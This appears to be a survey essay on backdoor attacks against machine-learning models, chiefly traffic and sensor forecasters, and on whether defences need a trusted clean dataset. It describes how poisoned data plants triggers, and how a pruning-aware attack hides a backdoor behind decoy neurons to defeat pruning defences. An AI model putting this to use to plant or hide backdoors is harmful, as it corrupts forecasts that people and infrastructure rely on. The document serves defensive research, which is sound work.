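# Backdoor Defences Without a Trusted Clean Dataset, and the Case of Time Series

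## Backdoors, clean data and how forecasting models are trained

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits may label ordinary images correctly but return a digit chosen by the attacker whenever an image has a small checkerboard stamped on it.

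Most research on backdoors concerns models that classify images or text. Attacks on forecasting models, which predict the next values of quantities such as traffic flow or temperature, came later, and *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first. Its motivating example is road traffic, where several countries already use forecasts to time traffic lights and a false forecast could cause jams.

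Many backdoor defences start from a small dataset that the defender knows is free of tampering. Whether the owner of a forecasting model can obtain such a dataset, or do without one, depends on how the attack enters the training data and how the model is trained on that data.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

*Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic method using BadNets, the first backdoor attack on image classifiers. The attacker takes a small share of the training examples, adds the trigger to each and changes its label to the one the attacker wants. The victim then trains the model as usual, reducing its average error over the clean and poisoned examples together. Because only the poisoned examples contain the trigger, the model can fit both groups by learning the ordinary task along with a rule that links the trigger to the attacker's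 label. This rule adds no error on clean inputs, since they never contain the trigger.

Some attackers also control the training, for instance because the victim downloads a finished model or pays an outside company to train one. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, separates these cases from pure data poisoning. A defender who trains a model on suspect data can inspect the data and change the training, but one who receives a finished model can only repair it or monitor its inputs.

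Two percentages measure the effect of a backdoor attack on a classifier. Accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model gives the attacker's label. BadNets reached an attack success rate of 99% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after poisoning 10% of the training data. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives typical thresholds: an attack has worked if accuracy stays close to that of a clean model and the attack success rate exceeds 50%, and a defence has worked if accuracy holds while the attack success rate falls to about zero.

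### From one long series to thousands of windows

The method for backdooring image classifiers applies fairly directly to time series classification, where each example is a whole recording, such as a heart-rate trace, with a single label. The attacker adds a trigger to some recordings and changes their labels.

A forecasting model is trained without labels of that kind. Its data form one long table with T rows (time steps) and C columns (channels). Each channel is one variable, such as one road sensor. PEMS03, a Californian traffic dataset used throughout this literature, has 358 channels and 26,208 time steps, five minutes apart.

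Each training example is a window of consecutive time steps from this table. The window at time t pairs the preceding L_in steps, called the history, with the following L_out steps, called the future. The model receives the history on all channels and outputs a forecast for all channels, and training reduces the gap between that forecast and the recorded future. Successive windows start one step apart, so a series of T steps yields T − L_in − L_out + 1 windows. With 12 steps of history and 12 of future, the usual setting in this work, the full PEMS03 series yields 26,185 windows, and consecutive windows share 23 of their 24 steps.

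A forecasting model's training labels come from the series itself. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the steps after the input the "ground-truth labels". Anyone who can alter the series can therefore alter both the inputs and the labels, and the defender has no separate set of labels to check for mistakes.

### What the attacker does to the series

The BackTime attack uses this opening. Its attacker can alter the training series but cannot control the training procedure. The attacker chooses some timesteps and some channels. On those channels, at each chosen timestep t, the attacker overwrites the four steps before t with a trigger and the seven steps from t onwards with a target pattern, the false future that the model is meant to learn to predict. The target pattern is a fixed shape, by default a cone, added to the last reading before the trigger, so the false future starts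 from the level the series had reached. Caps on the size of the trigger and the pattern keep both close to normal readings.

Once the victim has trained and deployed the model, the attacker writes a trigger into the latest four readings of the live feed. The forecast for the attacked channels then follows the false shape, and the other channels look normal.

The usual poisoning rates are 3% of time steps and 30% of channels. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic study of defences for forecasters, uses the same rates. On PEMS03, 30% of channels is about 107 sensors. Lin and colleagues define the 3% as the share of time steps at which an attack occurs, and each attack alters eleven readings on every attacked channel. The share of readings altered on those channels is therefore well above 3%, and could approach a third if no two injections overlapped.

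At these rates the attack works with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. When Lin and colleagues trained FEDformer, a Transformer-based forecaster, on clean PEMS03 data, its forecasts were on average 39.86 away from the target pattern. After poisoning, the distance on triggered inputs was 14.05, while the error on clean inputs rose only from 15.78 to 16.34.

*Mind the Intention* (2026), a study of backdoors in forecasts for electricity distribution, names three ways in which forecasting differs from classification here: continuous outputs, real-time attacks and "soft identification". Because the outputs are continuous, the defender has no finite list of labels to examine one by one. Because the attack happens in real time, the attacker must choose a trigger before knowing what the series will do next. Soft identification refers to windows that contain only part of a trigger or of a target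 pattern, so a window can be partly poisoned, whereas a stamped image is either poisoned or clean. Lin and colleagues treat the backdoor as active only when the whole trigger lies inside the window's history, and they grade the window by how much of the target pattern its future contains.

A later attack by Xiang and colleagues goes further by steering forecasts up to 720 steps long, but it assumes that the attacker runs the training platform. Nguyen and colleagues consider that assumption less practical and keep BackTime as their default threat.

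### What makes a clean set trusted

A trusted clean set is data that the defender has good reason to believe is untampered. Papers also call it a clean split or clean seeds, and *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) calls it a base set. That reason has to come from outside the suspect data. For example, the defender may have collected the readings personally or obtained them from a source that the attacker could not reach.

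An ordinary held-out split does not meet this standard. Practitioners routinely set aside part of their data before training, and both Lin and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues use 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Such a split tests how a model handles unseen data, but it does not protect against tampering, because the held-out data came through the same sensors and storage as the rest. If 3% of a dataset's examples are poisoned, a random draw of 100 has less than a 5% chance of being entirely clean. Validation on a poisoned split can also be misleading, because a model that has learned the backdoor predicts the split's false future values fairly well.

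A nearly clean set may not be good enough either. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that relied on 100 clean images and caught 99.95% of poisoned images. When they replaced one of the 100 with a poisoned image, the detector caught 3.11%. A method for removing backdoors from trained models cut the attack success rate to 12.58% when given 1,000 clean reference images, but the rate was 81.82% when eight of the 1,000 were poisoned. Both results concern images, and other methods in the same test tolerated more contamination.

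Published experiments can obscure how hard it is to get clean data, because researchers poison the data themselves and so know which examples are clean. They can then supply some of those examples to any defence that needs them. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, gave 5% of the training windows, all clean, to the defences that retrain a finished model. The operator of a real sensor network has no record of which windows are clean.

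### What the defender holds, and when a defence acts

A defender may have access to the training data, the training procedure, the finished model, or only the live inputs and resulting forecasts. Wu and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act, and Nguyen and colleagues apply the same four stages to forecasting.

| Stage | What the defender must hold | What the defence does |
|---|---|---|
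| Before training | The training data | Looks for poisoned examples and removes them |
| During training | The training data and the training procedure | Limits how much the model learns from suspect examples |
| After training | The finished model | Prunes or retrains the model to remove the backdoor |
| At inference | The live inputs and access to the model's outputs | Flags triggered inputs, or tries to recover the right answer |

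A defence at any of the four stages may require a trusted clean set. Of the 32 defences in Wu and colleagues' overview, more than twenty need a set of clean examples as input.

### Measuring a defence for a forecaster

Attack success rate has no direct equivalent in forecasting, because a forecast can be any distance from the attacker's target. Nguyen and colleagues use two averages instead. The clean error, MAE_C, is the mean absolute difference between the forecast and the values later recorded, on clean inputs. The triggered error, MAE_P, is the mean absolute difference between the forecast and the target pattern, on triggered inputs. A defender wants a low clean error and a high triggered error.

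Either figure alone can deceive. Nguyen and colleagues met "false wins", in which the triggered error rose mainly because the defence had made the model worse at forecasting in general. They therefore combine the two in a forecasting defence effectiveness rating, or FDER:

FDER = (max(0, ρ_P) − max(0, ρ_C) + 1) / 2

ρ_P = 1 − (MAE_P without the defence / MAE_P with the defence)

ρ_C = 1 − (MAE_C without the defence / MAE_C with the defence)

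The first ratio measures the gain in robustness, and the second measures the loss of ordinary accuracy. The rating runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means no net gain. Because the rating uses ratios, it can be compared across datasets whose errors differ in scale, such as PEMS03, where clean errors are around 17, and the electricity dataset ETTm1, where they are near 1.

For example, Nguyen and colleagues trained FEDformer on PEMS03 under the Random attack, which uses one fixed random trigger. Their own defence raised the clean error from 16.286 to 16.607 and the triggered error from 14.959 to 100.436. So ρ_C = 1 − 16.286/16.607 = 0.019, and ρ_P = 1 − 14.959/100.436 = 0.851. The rating is (0.851 − 0.019 + 1) / 2 = 0.916.

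The score levels off quickly as the triggered error grows. A defence that doubles the triggered error without raising the clean error scores 0.75, and one that multiplies it by ten scores 0.95, so very large triggered errors add little. The formula also doesn't penalise a defence for lowering the triggered error. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a pruning defence reduced the triggered error of the forecaster SimpleTM from 9.131 to 8.206, leaving it slightly closer to the attacker's target than before, and still scored 0.500.

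Published averages can also be misread, because the mean of several FDER ratings can differ from the FDER calculated from averaged errors. For the same defence, dataset and attack, Nguyen and colleagues report an average FDER of 0.868 over three forecasters, which is the mean of 0.916 for FEDformer, 0.945 for SimpleTM and 0.743 for TimesNet. Putting the averaged errors into the formula gives about 0.907 instead. SimpleTM's triggered error of 173.700 dominates the averaged errors and hides the weaker result for TimesNet, where the defence only doubled the triggered error, to 39.894.

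More importantly, the triggered error measures a forecast's distance from the attacker's target, and a forecast can be far from both the target and the truth. Lin and colleagues also point out that this distance will be small even after a failed attack if the target happens to resemble the series' actual future values.

The FEDformer figures illustrate the problem. Lin and colleagues' clean model was 39.86 from the target on clean inputs, while the defended model in the worked example was 100.436 from it on triggered inputs. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in their inputs and set-up, but if the defence had restored normal forecasts, we would hardly expect the distance to be two and a half times as large. The trigger may still be distorting the forecast, but in a direction the attacker did not choose.

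Nguyen and colleagues rely on the clean error to expose a model that is "simply wrong". The clean error can reveal a model that has become generally worse, but it includes no triggered inputs, so it cannot reveal one that forecasts well until a trigger arrives and then forecasts badly. Checking for this would require the error of triggered forecasts against the true future, which neither MAE_P nor FDER contains. Nguyen and colleagues do plot some forecasts in which the defended FEDformer partly recovers the true trend despite the trigger, but these are individual examples, and they report no average.

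## The case for requiring a trusted clean set

The operator of a real forecaster can't calculate these ratings, because measuring the triggered error requires the attacker's trigger and target pattern, and measuring the clean error requires windows that nobody has altered. With a trusted clean set, the operator can measure at least the clean error. The case for requiring one is that a defender with no reference for normal behaviour can't tell what to remove from a model or when to stop.

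### Why a defender needs a reference

A model fits poisoned examples along with clean ones, so an ordinary training run doesn't reveal the poisoning. Suppose a traffic series contains several hundred occasions when a particular four-step wobble precedes a cone-shaped rise in flow. An attacker may have inserted this pattern, or the wobble may be a genuine sign of a queue forming upstream. A forecaster should learn the pattern if it is genuine and ignore it if it was inserted, but the recorded numbers could be the same either way. Nguyen and colleagues accept that poisoned and clean samples can become hard to tell apart when the trigger and target imitate common patterns in the clean data. The defender has to know how traffic behaves when nobody tampers with the record to identify the pattern as a backdoor.

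A defender who is certain that a model contains a backdoor still has to decide how much of the network to remove. Removing enough will destroy any backdoor, but it will also make the model useless. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) removed neurons one by one from a layer in each of three backdoored networks. In each case, the attack's success rate fell abruptly once between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons were gone. They needed the trigger to measure that fall, and a real defender doesn't have it, so in their method they stop pruning when accuracy on clean validation data falls too far.

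When training is outsourced, a user sends training data to an outside company, which returns a finished and possibly backdoored model. The user already has trusted clean data if they kept back a validation set that the company never saw. The same would be true for someone who hired a dishonest platform to train a forecaster, as Xiang and colleagues assume for their attack. But keeping data back doesn't make it trustworthy if the attacker alters the sensor readings themselves. Later defences still assumed a trusted clean set when they addressed data poisoning, where such a set is much harder to obtain.

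Supporters of the requirement can reply that the clean set need not be large. Zeng and colleagues note that a set smaller than 1% of the poisoned dataset can be enough for an effective defence. If a few hundred verified examples can protect a model trained on many thousands of doubtful ones, verifying them may be worth the effort.

### Fine-tuning and attention distillation

The most direct use of clean data is fine-tuning, in which the defender trains the backdoored model for a little longer on clean examples only, usually with a low learning rate so that the weights don't move far. Since none of these examples contains the trigger, nothing reinforces the attacker's rule, and it may fade.

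Fine-tuning on clean data often doesn't remove a backdoor, and Liu and colleagues explain why. Gradient descent changes a weight only if the weight affects the error on the current examples. A neuron that responds only to the trigger outputs zero on clean inputs, so its weights don't affect the error and fine-tuning doesn't change them. In their experiments, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% on a face recogniser, but only from 77% to 43.5% on a speech recogniser and from 99.1% to 92.1% on a traffic-sign detector.

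Tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, show the same unevenness. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), fine-tuning reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack from 88.93% to 8.43%. It barely affected the Trojan attack, which still succeeded 99.92% of the time. Blended, an attack that mixes a faint picture into the whole image, still succeeded 92.40% of the time.

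Neural attention distillation, or NAD, tries to get more out of the same clean examples. It has two stages:

1. The defender makes a copy of the backdoored model and fine-tunes it on the clean set. This copy becomes the "teacher".
2. The defender then fine-tunes the original model, the "student", on the same clean set, with an extra penalty whenever its attention maps differ from the teacher's. An attention map summarises which parts of the input a layer responds to most strongly.

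The student's training loss is therefore

loss = error on the clean examples + β × (distance between the student's and teacher's attention maps)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the ordinary error, the penalty acts on the inner layers directly, so it can change parts of the network that plain fine-tuning would leave in place. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), which introduced the method, found it far more effective than standard fine-tuning or pruning at drawing the network's attention away from the trigger.

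NAD does less well in later comparisons. In the CIFAR-10 tests above, it reduced Blended's attack success rate to 3.84%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 93.06% to 80.79%. Trojan's success rate was still 99.76%, about the same as after plain fine-tuning, because the student has nothing better to copy if fine-tuning can't clean the teacher. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports a similar loss of accuracy in a separate comparison. NAD brought the success rates of BadNets, Blended and a third attack, SIG, below 0.5%, but lowered accuracy by nearly 12 percentage points each time. Some of NAD's apparent success may therefore come from general damage to the model, much like the "false wins" in forecasting.

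### Which neurons are normally active

Fine-pruning uses clean data as a record of normal activity before using it for training. The idea rests on an observation about BadNets-style attacks: triggered inputs activate neurons that clean inputs leave dormant. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Run the clean examples through the model and record each neuron's average activation in a late layer.
2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy after each removal.
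3. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount.
4. Fine-tune what remains on the clean examples.

Liu and colleagues describe three phases of pruning. Removing the first neurons has no effect because neither clean nor triggered inputs activate them. The next neurons removed are activated only by triggered inputs, so the attack weakens while accuracy holds. Finally, pruning removes neurons needed to classify clean inputs, accuracy drops, and the defender stops. With a permitted accuracy loss of 4%, pruning alone cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

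Both the ranking and the stopping rule depend on the purity of the clean set. If some of the "clean" examples contained the trigger, the backdoor neurons would activate and move up the ranking. If those examples also carried the attacker's labels, removing the backdoor would lower the measured accuracy, which is the defender's signal to stop.

Pruning has a weakness even with a perfectly clean set, and Liu and colleagues designed an attack to exploit it. The attacker, who controls the training, prunes a clean network, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, then puts the pruned neurons back as dormant decoys. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes only the decoys. For the face recogniser, the attack didn't weaken until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

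Fine-tuning after pruning is meant to close this gap. If the backdoor now shares neurons with normal behaviour, clean examples activate those neurons and fine-tuning can change them. For the speech recogniser, the results were:

| | Ordinary attack: accuracy / attack success | Pruning-aware attack: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.0% / 77.0% | 98.8% / 78.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 52.0% |
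| Fine-pruning | 98.8% / 2.0% | 98.6% / 0.0% |

The combination clearly works best here, but the explanation only partly fits the results. If sharing neurons exposes the backdoor to fine-tuning, fine-tuning alone should have worked better against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary one, but on speech it worked worse. Fine-pruning was also less effective on traffic signs, where 28.8% of ordinary attacks and 36.6% of pruning-aware attacks still succeeded, although that test counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker. In the 2026 comparison of image defences mentioned above, BadNets still succeeded 56.75% of the time after fine-pruning.

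Dormancy on clean data is only a stand-in for what the defender wants to know. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, use a more exact quantity, the trigger-activated change of a neuron:

change in neuron i = (activation on x with the trigger) − (activation on x without it)

With a clean set, the defender can compute the second term but not the first. Iwahana and colleagues found that earlier estimates based on clean data often matched the true changes poorly, so the methods that relied on them pruned or retrained the wrong neurons.

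Their own method tries to recover the missing term. Working in the layer just before the classification, they look for the smallest single shift s that would push every clean example into a given class k:

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (z_i + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every clean example i

Here z_i is the layer's output for example i, and w_k and w_j are the final-layer weights for the two classes. Backdoor training moves the attacked class's boundary towards the clean data, so the defender can identify that class by its unusually short shift. The defender then fine-tunes the model until clean examples keep their correct class after the shift. The method removes backdoors well on three image datasets. But it assumes a small clean reference set drawn from the same distribution as the training data. It also searches class by class, which can't be done with a forecaster's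 continuous output.

Clean examples can also help find the neurons involved in a backdoor. In *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, Min, Pham and Sun (2024) train the model to do badly on clean examples until its accuracy is close to guessing. They expect this "unlearning" to move the weights of backdoor-related neurons unusually far. They then restore the original weights, reset the suspicious neurons and retrain them on the clean examples, with a penalty that pushes the new weights away from the old ones.

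### Testing live inputs

A defender who can't change the model may still be able to screen its inputs. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) superimposes other images on each input, runs the blended copies through the model and measures the entropy, or unpredictability, of the predicted classes. An ordinary picture of a 3 blended with many other digits will produce a variety of predictions. If the picture contains a strong trigger, the model keeps predicting the attacker's class despite the blending, so low entropy is the warning sign.

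The defender uses clean data to make the blends and to learn how much entropy ordinary inputs produce. Without that baseline, the defender can't tell whether a value is low.

Nguyen and colleagues had to adapt this to forecasting, because a forecaster doesn't predict classes. They blended each incoming window with 100 windows sampled from a clean pool of 10,000. Instead of entropy, they measured how much the resulting forecasts varied, averaged over all channels and future steps.

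This version may run into two problems. The average covers every channel, but the usual attack affects only 30% of them. The target pattern also starts from the last reading before the trigger, so blending may shift the attacker's forecast up or down along with the input. An active backdoor would then produce varied forecasts, but the test relies on them being unusually similar.

### Clean samples in a defensive backdoor

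Clean data can also enter during training. Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, plant a second backdoor of the defender's own, which is supposed to overpower the attacker's. Their method, PDB, doesn't look for poisoned examples at all. The model trains on the whole poisoned dataset plus a small extra set made from reserved clean examples:

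extra set = {(x with the defender's trigger, h(y)) : (x, y) in the clean set}

The function h changes each label in a way the defender can reverse. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, h(y) might be y + 1, with 9 becoming 0. The defender then stamps the trigger on a clean picture of a 3 and adds it to the extra set with the label 4. Once the model is in use, the defender stamps the trigger on every input and reverses the label change on every output. For a picture of a 3, the model outputs 4, which the defender converts back to 3.

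If an attacker's trigger is also present, the two backdoors compete. The defender has some advantages. The defensive trigger can be large, and its pixel values can lie outside the range of a valid image, so an attacker can't reproduce it in an ordinary picture. Training can also give the stamped examples extra weight. However, the attacker's backdoor remains in the model and would work on any input without the defender's stamp.

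PDB therefore doesn't need to know which training examples are poisoned, but it does need the reserved examples to be labelled correctly. Suppose a reserved picture of a 3 contained the attacker's trigger and had the false label 0. PDB would add its own trigger and change the label to 1. This would teach the model to give an answer that decodes to 0 when both triggers are present, which is the outcome the defensive backdoor is meant to prevent.

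Wei and colleagues list several possible sources for the reserved set, including reputable data vendors, generative models, the internet and data cleansing. These sources vary widely in trustworthiness. Zeng and colleagues name internet scraping and buying from vendors as typical sources of untrusted data, and cleansing a poisoned dataset well enough to trust it is an unsolved problem. The clean set may also be less essential to the idea than PDB's design suggests. *P2P* (2025) takes a similar approach with language models, but plants its benign triggers in the untrusted data itself.

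For forecasting, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the label change with a small constant, δ. The defender adds δ to the futures of the stamped windows and subtracts it from each forecast. The defensive trigger is a run of the value −1, after normalisation, on all channels. The researchers also gave PDB the length of the attacker's trigger, which they describe as unrealistic, and report that it performs substantially worse without this information. This may be because the defender's trigger replaces readings, so a run of the right length in the right place could overwrite the attacker's trigger. If so, part of PDB's success in forecasting would have little to do with competing backdoors.

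### Thirteen defences on forecasting models

Nguyen and colleagues tested all five of these methods and eight other defences, all designed for classification. They changed only what forecasting required, such as replacing accuracy with mean absolute error. They tuned the main settings of many of the defences, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain the failures. The tests used the forecasters FEDformer, SimpleTM and TimesNet on three datasets: PEMS03, the 21-channel Weather dataset and the 7-channel ETTm1. Fine-tuning, NAD and the fine-tuning step of fine-pruning used the clean 5% of training windows, about 785 on PEMS03.

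Ten of the thirteen defences need clean data: fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, PDB, STRIP, TED, TED++, IMS, ESTI and IBD-PSC. The exceptions are Spectral, ABL and TeCo. The table gives the PEMS03 results for the ten defences that act before, during or after training, averaged over the three forecasters. Unlike Random, BackTime generates a trigger to suit each moment.

| Defence | Needs clean data | Random: MAE_C | Random: MAE_P | Random: FDER | BackTime: MAE_C | BackTime: MAE_P | BackTime: FDER |
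|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.634 | 17.772 | – | 17.607 | 14.201 | – |
| Spectral | No | 18.389 | 18.356 | 0.502 | 18.666 | 15.245 | 0.539 |
| ABL | No | 19.637 | 19.104 | 0.493 | 18.761 | 14.481 | 0.509 |
| TED | Yes | 18.434 | 20.063 | 0.528 | 18.606 | 13.953 | 0.495 |
| TED++ | Yes | 19.197 | 19.184 | 0.499 | 18.565 | 14.541 | 0.513 |
| IMS | Yes | 19.239 | 17.731 | 0.466 | 18.418 | 14.351 | 0.509 |
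| ESTI | Yes | 19.910 | 17.186 | 0.454 | 19.219 | 15.897 | 0.532 |
| NAD | Yes | 18.795 | 26.809 | 0.600 | 18.584 | 18.158 | 0.600 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 19.003 | 30.909 | 0.625 | 18.934 | 18.196 | 0.594 |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 19.020 | 31.643 | 0.633 | 18.686 | 19.736 | 0.623 |
| PDB | Yes | 18.630 | 54.690 | 0.693 | 18.967 | 22.397 | 0.639 |

Only the methods in the last four rows show a consistent gain, and all four use clean data. Spectral and ABL, which use no clean data, stay close to 0.5. The pattern is similar on the other datasets, with exceptions such as Spectral's 0.628 against Random on Weather.

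The protection in those four rows is partial. Against BackTime, PDB made the triggered error 1.58 times as large and raised the clean error by 7.7%. For FEDformer alone, fine-pruning did best of the four, increasing the distance between triggered forecasts and the attacker's target from 10.760 to 21.445. Lin and colleagues' clean FEDformer had a distance of about 40 on clean inputs. The set-ups differ, but the gap suggests that the repaired model's forecasts are still biased towards the target.

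Most of the benefit in the four rows seems to come from training the model on clean windows. Fine-pruning adds a pruning step to fine-tuning, which uses clean data as a record of normal activity. That step raises the rating by only 0.008 against Random and 0.029 against BackTime. NAD, which adds attention maps, scores below plain fine-tuning against Random and barely above it against BackTime.

Defences that use clean data mainly for comparison did badly. TED and TED++ follow each example's nearest neighbours through the layers of the model and look for unusual paths. Nguyen and colleagues attribute their failure to the channels without a trigger, which dominate any score calculated for a whole window. They say IMS, which uses clean data to learn which parts of the model to prune, failed for a similar reason, because its search for a trigger spreads over all the channels when only some contain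 one. Clean data therefore can't help much if a defence compares whole windows when the trigger is in only some channels.

The three remaining defences test live inputs, and Nguyen and colleagues score them by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input looks more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On PEMS03, STRIP scored 0.518 against Random and 0.501 against BackTime, IBD-PSC scored 0.364 and 0.486, and TeCo, which needs no clean data, scored 0.563 and 0.478.

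Some detectors scored far below 0.5. IBD-PSC, which rescales part of the model and flags inputs whose predictions barely change, scored 0.047 against Random with SimpleTM on Weather, so it separated triggered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. Reversing the rule wouldn't work in general, because the same detector scored 0.573 on TimesNet in the same test. STRIP's scores on Weather also varied, from 0.171 to 0.737, depending on the forecaster and the attack. A defender would need some triggered inputs to learn whether to reverse the rule, which a clean set doesn't contain.

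Nguyen and colleagues also reject these detectors as too slow. STRIP took 278 seconds to process 200 PEMS03 windows, while ordinary forecasting took 2.5 seconds. But STRIP's time works out to about 1.4 seconds per window, and PEMS03 readings arrive every five minutes, so for this dataset at least, poor detection is a more serious problem than speed.

In the comparison, existing methods without clean data failed on forecasters, but this doesn't show that such methods must fail. Although every consistently successful method used a clean set, the methods differ in many other ways, and only three of the thirteen did not use one. Nguyen and colleagues also left out defences that depend on discrete labels or on semi-supervised learning, including at least one designed to avoid clean data. Their own defence, TimeGuard, needs no clean set and scores higher than all ten in the table.

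### When clean data does not help

Averages over three forecasters hide large differences. These are the ratings for the four partly successful defences on PEMS03 against Random:

| Defence | FEDformer | SimpleTM | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.832 | 0.602 | 0.441 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.831 | 0.631 | 0.438 |
| NAD | 0.799 | 0.559 | 0.442 |
| PDB | 0.696 | 0.913 | 0.470 |

PDB has the highest average because of its results on SimpleTM. On FEDformer it is the weakest of the four, even though it is given the trigger length, so a defender who looks only at the averages could easily choose the wrong method.

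On TimesNet, none of the four reached 0.5. Fine-tuning on clean windows raised the triggered error by only 5%, from 19.351 to 20.279, but raised the clean error by 20%, from 19.104 to 22.852, so the owner would have had a worse forecaster with almost the same backdoor. Fine-tuning also stayed below 0.5 on this combination of model and dataset against the other attacks in the comparison, including BackTime.

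Overfitting to the small set of 785 windows may partly explain this failure, but TimesNet's clean error rose under all ten defences in this test, to between 20.5 and 23.9, including those that never trained on that set. Any departure from normal training seems to raise this model's clean error on this dataset. Fine-tuning did better with TimesNet elsewhere, scoring 0.653 against Random on Weather and 0.520 on ETTm1. The failure is therefore specific to this model and dataset, but a defender would have no warning of it, because they would see the clean error rise without being able to see that the backdoor had survived.

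### How small and how pure the set can be

These forecasting results assume that the 5% is entirely clean. Zeng and colleagues tested five defences when the supposedly clean data was contaminated. The two already described, a detector and a backdoor-removal method called I-BAU, failed at contamination of 1% or less.

The other three defences deteriorated more gradually. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. It cut the attack success rate from 97.4% to 18.83% with 1,000 clean images, but only to 62.67% when 30 of those images were poisoned. MNTD judges whether a model contains a backdoor. When 10 of its 1,000 images were poisoned, its AUROC fell from 99.92% to 62.78%, where 50% is random guessing. MW-Net, which gives less weight to wrongly labelled training examples, was the most tolerant. When 20 of its 100 reference images had wrong labels, its accuracy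 fell from 91.18% to 81.84%, still above the 69.99% of ordinary training.

Comparing Neural Cleanse with I-BAU helps to explain why some defences tolerate more contamination in the clean set than others. Both add a trigger to some of the clean images and train the model to give the right answer anyway, but I-BAU adds it to fewer images. Zeng and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples in the clean set, which train the model to respond to the trigger, then easily outweigh these few images. If they are right, tolerance to contamination depends on how a defence uses its clean set as well as on the set's purity, and a designer could try to improve that tolerance.

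Recent research has focused more on reducing the amount of clean data a defence needs. Min and colleagues designed their unlearning method for a small clean set because large ones are often impractical or too expensive. *PBP* (2024) repairs malware classifiers by fine-tuning them on a portion of clean data and tests how the size of that portion affects the result. Iwahana and colleagues also assume only a small reference set. These studies concern classifiers, and they don't establish a minimum that holds across models and attacks. For forecasters, Nguyen and colleagues chose the 5% in their tests as part of the set-up rather than measuring it as a requirement.

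A smaller set is easier to verify and less likely to contain a poisoned example by accident. At a poisoning rate of 3%, ten examples drawn at random have a 74% chance of all being clean, far better than the draw of 100 considered earlier. But a defender who doesn't check them would still get a contaminated set about one time in four, and one poisoned example among ten is a contamination of 10%, more than ten times the level at which I-BAU failed.

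## The case that time series cannot supply a trusted clean set

Drawing ten examples instead of a hundred helps a defender only if they can check the ten. With images, someone can compare a picture of a 3 with its label and reject the pair if the two disagree. Six arguments suggest that a forecasting series allows no such check, or that the result of a check would soon stop being useful. Researchers have measured parts of some of these arguments but only asserted others.

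### Checking a series by eye

The most familiar argument is that people can't read a raw series the way they read an image. Lin and colleagues call this "human unreadability". Interpreting a series often takes specialist knowledge, such as financial expertise for share prices, so Lin and colleagues expect people to miss alterations they would notice in a picture or a text. They conclude only that human judgement is a poor test of whether an attack is stealthy, so they tested theirs with anomaly detectors and didn't show the altered series to anyone.

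Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that manual inspection is unreliable, and a trusted clean dataset "prohibitively expensive" to build, because spotting abnormal fluctuations takes expertise in a field such as finance or healthcare. Elsewhere they cite Lin and colleagues for the high cost of a verified clean subset, but Lin and colleagues don't discuss that cost. It is plausible that people struggle to spot these fluctuations, but neither group reports a trial with expert readers, or the price or hours needed to build a clean dataset.

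Inspecting enough data for a clean set would probably not take long. The training part of PEMS03 has about 15,700 time steps, and the fine-tuning defences received 5% of its windows, which come from 808 consecutive steps. That is 2.8 days of readings from 358 sensors, or roughly a thousand daily charts. At a minute per chart, an inspector would finish in about 17 hours. It is harder to establish whether anyone could rely on the result.

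Lin and colleagues limit the trigger to 0.2 standard deviations of the training data and the target pattern to 0.4. They also train the trigger's values to sum to roughly zero, so that it rises and falls like ordinary sensor noise. An experienced traffic engineer may be no better than anyone else at spotting a four-step change of that size. But this difficulty isn't unique to time series, since some image triggers are also invisible to people.

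*Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection and Classification in Ambulatory Electrocardiograms Using a Deep Neural Network* (Hannun, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) measured how well experts read another kind of series, heart traces. It compared individual cardiologists' readings with the consensus of an expert committee. Although the cardiologists were trained readers looking for rhythms they knew, their average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.78, where 1 would mean full agreement.

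*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress* (Wu and Keogh, 2021) identified labelling errors in widely used test data for anomaly detectors. One benchmark series records taxi demand in New York and has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and Christmas. Wu and Keogh argued that other days, including public holidays such as Independence Day and Labor Day, were just as unusual but had no label.

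Neither study tested whether people could find tampering, so the evidence is indirect. It gives reason to doubt a single expert's verdict that a stretch of data is clean, but it doesn't show that checking is useless. The cardiology study relied on a committee's consensus as its reference.

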